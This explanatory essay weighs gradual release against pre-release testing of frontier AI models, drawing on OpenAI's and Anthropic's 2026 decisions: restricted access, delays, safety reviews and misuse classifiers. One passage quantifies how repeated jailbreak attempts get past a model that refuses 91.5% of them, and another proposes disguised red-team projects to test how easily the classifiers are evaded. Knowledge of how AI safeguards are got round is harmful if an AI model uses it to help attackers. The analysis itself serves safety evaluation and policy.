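Developers and policymakers disagree about how much of the evidence must be gathered before release. OpenAI remains the best-known defender of learning through gradual release. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed iterative deployment among the foundations of its framework for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, recommends that governments take much the same approach by agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as AI improves.

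On this view, hidden misuse is a reason to build better detection. A developer that keeps a model back also learns nothing about how the public would misuse it, and testers have guessed wrong before. OpenAI, for example, prepared for long misleading articles and got medical spam. Delay can also harm people who defend computer systems. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which they can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers widely have the same abilities. If open-weight models catch up in about half a year, a developer that spends those months waiting for certainty will use up much of the window.

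The opposing view is that skilled testing and restricted access have to come before general release when the potential misuse is rare and catastrophic, because developers may not learn of it until the catastrophe happens. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Amodei added in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them.

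Suppose one user in a million would attempt a catastrophe. A first stage of release to 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person, so the developer will probably see no attempt at that stage, however dangerous the model is. When the release expands to 10 million people, it will include about ten such users at once. Developers can learn a lot about scams from gradual release long before everyone has access, but they may learn nothing about these rare users until the last stage.

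The two companies differ less in practice than in these arguments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, even if no one has misused an earlier model. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and Anthropic sells its models to the public and studies how people use them.

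The remaining dispute is mainly about how much harm the first mistake would do and how soon the developer would notice it. For spam and most fraud, OpenAI's position seems clearly right, because a developer can limit the damage and will have many cases to learn from. Better detection is still worth having for biological weapons, but a developer can't responsibly use the public release to test it. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the harm from a stolen customer database is recoverable but the harm from an attack on a power grid may not be.

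### What the companies did in 2026

None of the major release decisions of 2026 waited for evidence of public misuse. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, explains that the company was not releasing the model publicly because its cybersecurity abilities could create a risk of misuse. Anthropic had tested the model, seen a large jump in ability and restricted access on that basis. The partners could use the model to defend their systems, but because they were vetted, their use could not show Anthropic what criminals would do with it.

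OpenAI faced a similar decision over Astra. In August, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model, and it scaled up testing of its safeguards. Meanwhile, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

Astra also shows what gradual release can achieve. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI credits automated attacks by its own testers with finding many of the universal jailbreaks it fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from watching real users. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model, which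 is why OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and later investigation.

By November, OpenAI had made its procedure more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. It accepts that asking for stronger evidence slows releases. Outside parties also test the misuse protections of its most capable models.

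Monitoring continues after release. According to a Japanese summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse and distillation, combining evidence from several accounts.

These reviews are a step towards safety cases, but OpenAI considers the work unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines cover training runs, where the main worry is what the model itself might do. A safety case for misuse would need much of what Clymer and colleagues describe, including an estimate of how long evasion takes.

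Anthropic's decision in November is the most revealing. In an essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also announced a separate delay, not prompted by any specific incident, of at least six weeks in training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

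Only about two months earlier, Anthropic had reported no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models. It was right not to treat that as sufficient reason to release stronger ones. If the classifiers are weaker than Anthropic had believed, its chance of detecting misuse over the summer was probably lower too, which makes the September finding less reassuring. The classifiers may still have been good enough for the models of the time, since Amodei's standard applies to more capable ones.

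The pause will produce no evidence of how the public would misuse the withheld models, so Anthropic will have to rely largely on tests to decide when to end it. Outsiders will want to know how demanding those tests are. According to Johnson, the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could run disguised projects that the people who built the classifiers have never seen, and publish how many got past the classifiers.
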